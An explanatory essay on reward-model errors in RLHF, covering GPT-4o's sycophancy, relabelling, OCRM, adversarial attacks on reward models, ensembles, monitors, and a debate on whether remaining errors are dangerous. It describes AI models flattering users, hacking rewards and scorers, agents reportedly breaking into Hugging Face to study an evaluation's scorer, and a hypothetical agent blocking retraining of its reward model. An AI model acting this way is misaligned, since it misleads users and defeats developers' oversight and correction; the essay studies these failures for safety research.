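The ratings themselves may also have been at fault. A thumbs-up records how a user feels about an answer at the time, which may differ from how much the answer helps them. In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said something similar: it had focused too much on short-term feedback and paid too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This would be feedback error. It is compatible with the later explanation, since giving more weight to short-term ratings increases the effect of their faults.

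The argument about nested failures would apply only if a learned reward had also misjudged what users liked. Users can't rate every answer a policy gives during training, so OpenAI presumably needed a model to predict their ratings, but its account doesn't describe one. Such a model could have learned from the ratings that agreement is good, and then rewarded more extreme flattery than users would have approved of. The favourable A/B tests count against this but don't rule it out, since users could have liked the update overall without liking its most flattering answers.

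The policy could also have generalized badly. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. If training never rewarded flattery based on remembered details, the policy may have learned to flatter in conversations without those details and carried that behavior over to conversations that had them.

OpenAI could separate these explanations by running each reward signal on pairs of candid and flattering answers and asking users from the same population to rate them. If the signal based on ratings favoured flattery more than the users did, the learned reward would be at fault. If it matched their preferences, the fault would lie in the ratings, the weights or both. Retraining with the old weights, or without one of the changes, would show how much each contributed. OpenAI's account includes no such tests. It supports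 calling the policy's failure outer, but doesn't establish whether an inner failure of a reward model came first.

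## Repairing reward models, and whether the remaining errors are dangerous

The right repair for GPT-4o's flattery depends on whether it came from users' ratings or from a reward model that predicted those ratings badly. Better labelers, more time for checking and clearer instructions reduce feedback error, u − h, but they don't help a reward model that extrapolates badly from correct labels. In the example of correctness and length, perfect labelers would have marked the pairs the same way, so the reward model would still have overrated length.

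Repairing a reward model makes it predict its labelers' choices more accurately, including their mistakes. If three confident paragraphs about Saturn fool the labelers, a reward model that generalizes better will reward those paragraphs more reliably.

### New labels for the policy's own answers

The most direct way to repair a reward model's errors is to have people compare the policy's own answers, then retrain the reward model on the old and new comparisons together. Policy training makes overrated answers easier to find. In the earlier example with three kinds of answer, flawed answers made up 0.1 percent of the starting model's output and 35 percent of the policy's at a β of 0.5. As a result, 46 percent of random pairs from the policy compare a flawed answer with another kind, up from 0.2 percent of pairs from the starting model.

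Training makes a model give underrated answers less often, so repeated rounds of labelling can leave the error undetected. Suppose the starting model gives a short correct answer 40 percent of the time and a long wrong one 60 percent of the time. Labelers would favour the short answer by 2 points, but the reward model scores it 1 point lower than the long one. With β at 0.25, training cuts the short answer's share to 1.2 percent. Pairs that compare a short answer with a long one then fall from 48 percent of all pairs to 2.4 percent.

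Each of those pairs has an excess loss of 0.83. If the reward model is right about all the other pairs, its average excess loss drops from 0.40 to 0.02. It now looks accurate on the policy's answers, although it still ranks the two kinds of answer in the wrong order. Developers can guard against this by including answers from the starting model and from earlier policies in every round of comparisons, but many of the labels they collect will be for pairs the reward model already gets right.

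Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, propose a way to spend a limited labelling budget. They sample several answers to each prompt from the starting model and look for those on which the starting model and the reward model disagree most. For each answer they compute

conflict = | (r̂(y) − mean r̂) / sd(r̂) − (log π₀(y) − mean log π₀) / sd(log π₀) |

where the means and standard deviations are over the sampled answers to that prompt. An answer whose score is 1.5 standard deviations above average, and whose log-probability is 1 below, has a conflict of 2.5. People review the answers with the highest conflict, and the developers then retrain the reward model and the policy.

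In one example from Liu and colleagues, the reward model gave a high score to instructions for dumping toxic chemicals unnoticed. Its training data had not covered environmental damage. The starting model gave the same answer a low probability, and this conflict between the two models made the answer stand out. Liu and colleagues report better alignment on two tasks after people reviewed a small number of such cases.

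The method can miss flaws in two ways. First, it treats agreement as a sign of safety because it assumes the starting model is strong. But developers often build the reward model and the policy from the same language model, so both may favour a confident wrong answer for the same reason. Second, it samples from the starting model, so it seldom finds rare flaws. It would take about 700 samples to have an even chance of seeing an answer with a probability of one in a thousand, whereas the trained policy in the example gives such an answer about one time in three.

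### Reweighting the labels that already exist

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to improve the reward model without any new labels. Their method, OCRM, gives more weight to the old comparisons that the current policy would be likely to produce. The weight for a pair is

w = [π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x)] / [π₀(y₁ | x) · π₀(y₂ | x)]

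The probability that a labeler prefers y₁ to y₂ is the same whichever model wrote the answers, so it cancels out of the weight. The weighted average loss on the old pairs then estimates the loss on pairs from the policy. In the three-answer example with β at 0.5, a pair with one good and one flawed answer gets a weight of about 305, while a pair with one good and one mediocre answer gets 0.28.

Reweighting helps when a reward model cannot match people's choices everywhere. Ordinary training makes such a model accurate on the starting model's answers, while reweighting makes it accurate on the policy's current answers. Ackermann and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny reward model of four hidden units that scores points on a plane. Standard training improved the policy for a while and then stalled, but with reweighting the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds.

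Reweighting cannot add information that the comparisons lack. If every pair differs by the same amount in correctness and length, reweighting the pairs does not change the reward model's relative preference for length. It also cannot help with a kind of answer that appears in no pair. Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper bound on the reweighted model's error, but the bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, so it becomes looser as the policy moves away from the starting model.

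They tested OCRM on language models with a gold reward model in place of human labelers. Summaries from a model with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 62.9 percent of the time after ordinary PPO and 73.6 percent after OCRM. On a chatbot task the gains were only about 3 or 4 points. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, OCRM raised the win rate on summaries from 57.0 to 70.4 percent.

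It is less clear that the reweighting produced these gains. Very large weights make the estimate noisy, so in the language experiments Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power of 0.001. If one weight is a million times another, this leaves them only 1.4 percent apart. The weights of whole answers can differ by much larger factors, but the correction is still mild. OCRM also changes the KL penalty, which after each round measures distance from the latest policy instead of from the starting model. Separate runs on the summarization task show the effect of that change alone.

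| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, restarting the optimizer and value estimates | 60.0% |
| PPO, moving the KL reference | 67.5% |
| OCRM, reward model reweighted once | 68.6% |
| OCRM, reward model reweighted twice | 71.7% |

Moving the reference accounts for most of the improvement. Each figure comes from a single run. Results in the main comparison varied by 2 or 3 points between runs, so the difference between 67.5 and 68.6 percent may be due to chance.

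The formula for the best policy shows what moving the reference does. If the policy fully optimizes against the first reward model r̂₁, and the next round starts from that policy and uses r̂₂, the result is proportional to

π₀(y) · exp([r̂₁(y) + r̂₂(y)] / β)

When r̂₂ equals r̂₁, two rounds are equivalent to one round with half the penalty. Real training stops short of the optimum, though, and Ackermann and colleagues found that weakening the penalty in ordinary PPO helped but did not match OCRM.

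The formula also complicates repairs, because the first reward model's mistakes stay in the sum. Suppose r̂₁ gives the flawed answers 4 points, as before, and a corrected r̂₂ gives them their true value of −1. With β at 0.5, the share of flawed answers falls from 35 percent after the first round to 1.1 percent after the second. If the developers instead returned the policy to its starting point and trained it on r̂₂ alone, the share would be 0.002 percent. Some researchers have proposed this kind of rollback, in which developers train a policy, collect people's judgements of its answers, discard the policy, and repeat from the earlier checkpoint with a better reward model. A large difference between the old and new policies would also show what the old reward model had got wrong. The drawback is that developers must repeat the policy training each time.

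### Searching for errors before the policy finds them

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, look for errors deliberately. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a separate policy to write answers that the target reward model r̂₁ scores highly and a second reward model r̂₂ scores very low. This adversarial policy's reward is

r̂₁(y) − λ · r̂₂(y)

if r̂₁ scores the answer above the starting model's average for that prompt, and something much lower if it doesn't. They set λ between 8 and 12. Without the extra weight on r̂₂, the policy can earn reward from answers that both models consider good but score differently. In a synthetic test, removing that weight cut the success rate from 93 to 16 percent.

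They attacked three leading reward models and asked four people to judge 50 pairs for each method. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the adversarial answer and the people preferred the other one. For comparison, they also tried answers from a policy they had trained for three times as long as was useful.

| Target reward model | Adversarial policy | Over-optimized policy |
|---|---|---|
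| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% |

Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model to answers without punctuation. Human judges disliked these answers, so the errors came from the reward models and not from human feedback.

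In the table, a dedicated search found such errors most of the time, while ordinary over-optimization found them in about one case in five. Bukharin and colleagues note that the over-optimized policy often wrote good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting. A high success rate for a dedicated attack therefore exaggerates how dangerous these errors are in normal training.

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 adversarial answers to its training data. They pair each one with an ordinary answer and label the adversarial answer as rejected, without checking the label. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before, but in the synthetic test their best quality was only slightly higher. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the policies worse,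 perhaps because the examples were too alike. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

A reward model that resists one attack may not resist another. The method also relies on the second reward model to give bad answers low scores, so if both models overrate confident answers, the search will miss bad answers that sound confident. The automatic labels are reliable only because the adversarial answers are plainly bad. If two answers about the shortest day were both plausible, someone would still have to check which was right.

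### Ensembles, pessimistic scores and the KL penalty

Developers can also use disagreement between reward models during policy training. They train several reward models with different data or random seeds and reward the policy with the average score. A more pessimistic version subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation:

score = mean(r̂₁, …, r̂ₙ) − k · sd(r̂₁, …, r̂ₙ)

If three models give a flawed answer 4, 1 and −2 points, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is about 2.4. With k set to 1, subtracting the standard deviation from the average gives a score of about −1.4. If all three models give the answer 4 points, the penalty is zero and the answer still scores 4. Models trained on the same comparisons from the same starting network are likely to share errors. Bukharin and colleagues summarize earlier studies as showing that ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it.

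Their own measurements also suggest that a pessimistic score mostly adds noise on ordinary answers. Disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with quality on answers from the starting model (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 on answers from the adversarial policy, so disagreement is a good warning about very strange answers. Adv-RM did as well as or better than both kinds of ensemble in the synthetic test.

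The KL penalty limits the policy's exposure to the reward model's errors but doesn't correct them. In the three-answer example, the reward model gives flawed answers 4 points whatever the value of β. The error returns if developers later use the same reward model with fewer restrictions. For example, in best-of-n sampling with 1,000 answers from the starting model, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is flawed, in which case a flawed answer will get the highest score and be selected. The penalty also discourages excellent answers that the starting model rarely gave.

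### Errors that an agent could exploit without trying them

These repairs leave some errors in place, and researchers disagree about how much those errors matter. The most alarming argument is that the planning agent described earlier could carry out a harmful plan before anyone had labelled a similar one. The plan might include preventing developers from retraining the reward model, because a corrected model would lead to outcomes that the current one scores lower.

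The remaining errors can lead to catastrophe only if several conditions hold at once. The agent must pursue the score itself and be able to predict the results of actions it has never tried. The reward model must also badly overrate some outcome that the agent can bring about and that is hard to reverse. An ordinary chatbot trained by RLHF doesn't obviously meet the first condition, since its training reinforced particular answers and may not have given it any goal concerning the score. Not every overrated outcome is terrible, either. If the reward model is nearly right, the outcomes it scores highest may still be close to the ones people would choose.

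One possible defence is to use a detector to penalize outcomes unlike anything in the training data. Recognizing that an outcome is unfamiliar is easier than judging how good it is. But an agent that plans well may look for outcomes that fool both the reward model and the detector. The penalty also changes the agent's goal, giving it a reason to keep the world from changing, even in ways people would welcome.

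*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues from the history of machine learning that such errors will persist. Many alignment plans use helper systems, such as reward models, to train or check the main system, and these plans fail if the main system can exploit the helper. The post rates this risk as high for RLHF, because training directly rewards the main system for answers that exploit the reward model. It rates the risk as low to medium for imitation learning, where the system is trained only to match demonstrations and isn't rewarded for exploiting a helper. However, imitation learning stops improving at roughly human performance.

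Part of the evidence comes from image classifiers. Researchers discovered in 2013 that tiny changes to an image could make a classifier give the wrong answer, and nearly ten years of work on defences had not solved the problem. One of the best defences guaranteed 77.8 percent accuracy against very small changes, but only 54.6 percent against changes up to three times as large, which people still could not see.

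Greater ability doesn't necessarily remove such weaknesses. KataGo plays the board game Go better than any human, yet FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent that beat it 97 percent of the time, using less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers had expected KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit because the whole purpose of a Go program is to resist an opponent.

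In a 2023 post, FAR.AI estimated a 20 percent chance that the problem would be solved before AI transforms society, a 45 percent chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35 percent chance that it would never be solved. These are personal judgements, and "solved" means only that nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. The examples also come from attackers whose only purpose was to defeat the system. A policy in RLHF, by contrast, faces a KL penalty, trains for a limited time and is scored by a reward model that developers can update. FAR.AI agrees that human correction helps when developers keep retraining the reward model, but warns that the main system may find errors faster than people can correct them. It therefore favours alignment methods that still work when helper systems, such as the reward model, are faulty over trying to make every helper robust.

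### The case that these errors are mostly harmless

One defender of FAR.AI's argument divided the possible failures of RLHF into three types: labelers may reward the wrong thing (feedback error), the reward model may fail to predict the labelers (reward model error), or the policy may pursue something other than the reward (a dangerous form of the reward-result gap). The defender considered all three plausible sources of danger and saw no reason to worry less about reward model error than about the others.

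A sceptic replied that reward model error should be "totally benign" and lead only to somewhat less useful systems. On this view, the reward model only has to be right about the answers the current policy gives, not every possible answer, and developers can keep it accurate on those by collecting labels often enough. A less robust reward model needs more rounds of labelling, which lowers sample efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from each label. The sceptic added that such errors don't require a clever policy, so they should appear early, while they do little harm, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to fix them.

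This argument is persuasive for errors like the Saturn answer. Labelers can recognize the mistake if they check, a few wrong answers do little lasting harm, and new comparisons can correct the score. Even when an underrated answer disappears from the comparisons, its loss lowers quality but poses no obvious danger.

The defender first responded that repairing the reward model could take an enormous number of labels. The number may grow slowly if the reward model learns a general lesson from each correction, but it could grow exponentially if people have to correct most errors one at a time. In that case, developers might as well drop the reward model and have people reward the policy directly. The sceptic answered that larger models had so far needed fewer labels, and expected that trend to continue.

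The defender doubted that the trend would hold once training had to teach skills that the people who wrote the model's training text didn't have. RLHF currently draws out abilities that the starting model already has, which takes relatively little training. Teaching a new ability takes many more steps, and the policy may exploit the reward model before people can label enough of its answers. The sceptic suspected that even superhuman ability might not need such long training, since predicting human writing well enough may already require a model to know more than the writers.

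When pressed on which concern mattered most, the defender chose a different one. A mistaken reward might strengthen some part of the policy that works against the developers' aims. When the developers later notice and penalize the behaviour, training might remove that part or teach it to avoid detection. In the second case, a brief error has a lasting effect that better labels don't undo. This is the best argument for the rollback described above, because returning to an earlier checkpoint removes whatever the mistaken rewards taught the policy. The defender expected rollback to need many more labels than ordinary RLHF, and suggested measuring the difference to find out how serious the reward model's weaknesses really are.

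Their disagreement is narrower than it first appears because they are discussing different cases. The sceptic was discussing cases in which no single answer can do great harm, and frequent relabelling is a reasonable response to those. The sceptic also accepted that a reward model that was always right would be very valuable for blocking dangerous outputs after release. The planning argument concerns cases where one action can do irreversible harm, for which frequent relabelling is a poor response.

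### Do the errors appear early?

The sceptic's claim that errors appear early, while they do little harm, can be tested. Pan et al. (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that more capable agents usually exploited a faulty reward more, earning a higher score but a lower true reward. In some cases, once the agent's ability passed a threshold, its behaviour changed in kind and the true reward dropped sharply. A fault that looks harmless in a weak agent can therefore become serious in a stronger one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no such effect when they compared two policy sizes, so how often this happens with reward models for language is uncertain.

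*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that recent models also find exploits differently from older agents, which stumbled on high-scoring tricks by trial and error. Recent models often reason about how their evaluators will grade them, then deliberately take several steps they know are unwanted to score well. This weakens the claim that exploiting a reward needs no cleverness. Although simple exploits don't need it, elaborate ones do and may appear only in advanced models.

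MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) provide some support for the fear of lasting effects. They found that a language model that learned to hack its rewards in training also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. But the rewards came from automatic checks on programming tasks, not from a reward model fitted to human comparisons. The result carries over best to cases where the policy can tell that it is cheating. A model that makes a failing program appear to pass its tests may well represent this as cheating, but one that gradually learns to write longer, more confident answers may not, and may not generalize from the reward to other kinds of misbehavior.

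METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents which broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed to be mainly interested in how the evaluation's scorer worked. This supports part of the planning argument, since the agents took elaborate and harmful steps outside their task because of a scorer. But the scorer was not a network that had generalized badly from comparisons, so the incident doesn't support the part about reward models. Agents could take a similar interest in a learned reward, but we can't tell from this incident how often such a reward would overrate a harmful outcome.

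### Whether more monitors would solve the problem

Developers could add safeguards to a reward model, such as a monitor model that reads the policy's reasoning and lowers the reward when it finds signs of cheating. One objection is that this only creates another imperfect reward. The policy trains on the combined output of the reward model and the monitor, so any mistake they share becomes part of its training objective. On this view, "reward hacking" is a misleading name, because the policy is doing what it is rewarded for and the fault is in the reward.

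In the three-answer example, a monitor is much less effective when optimization is strong. Suppose it catches 99 percent of the flawed answers and subtracts 10 points from their scores. With β at 0.5, flawed answers fall from 35 percent of the policy's output to 0.5 percent. With β at 0.25, they fall only from 99.6 to 71 percent, because the stronger optimization greatly raises the probability of the few flawed answers that the monitor misses.

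Even when a proxy ranks every answer correctly, a policy can raise its score while lowering its true value. Suppose good, mediocre and bad answers score 3, 2 and 0, while their true values are 3, 1 and 0. A policy that gives good answers 60 percent of the time and bad ones 40 percent has a mean score of 1.8 and a mean value of 1.8. Switching to mediocre answers every time raises the score to 2 and lowers the value to 1. Skalse and colleagues would call this proxy hackable. They showed that developers usually can't avoid the problem by leaving terms out of a reward or ignoring fine distinctions. But a hackable proxy isn't necessarily catastrophic, since fully optimizing this one would still lead to good answers every time.

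Another proposal is to train the reward model and the policy against each other, as Adv-RM does, so that both improve. The objection is that the policy can get any number of scores from the reward model, while the reward model learns what people want only from a limited supply of human labels. More computing power helps find doubtful answers but doesn't show which of them people would accept. This imbalance may be less serious than it sounds, because judging an answer is often easier than producing one, and one label may improve the reward model's scores on many similar cases.

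A third option is to keep a range of reward functions that fit the comparisons and avoid actions that any of them rates as disastrous. A range represents the uncertainty left by the labels better than a single score does. In the example of correctness and length, the system would keep both rules because the labels cannot distinguish them. But developers still have to decide which reward functions to consider and how likely each one is, and the right one may not be among them.

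Present systems may not be close to the limit of what monitoring can do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had reportedly received a task they could not complete because required files were missing. If prompted, any competent language model would have classified breaking into another company as unacceptable, but nothing passed that judgement to the scorer. Proposed remedies include letting an agent report that a task is impossible, rewarding it separately for admitting afterwards that it cheated, and auditing a random sample of attempts that every monitor approved.
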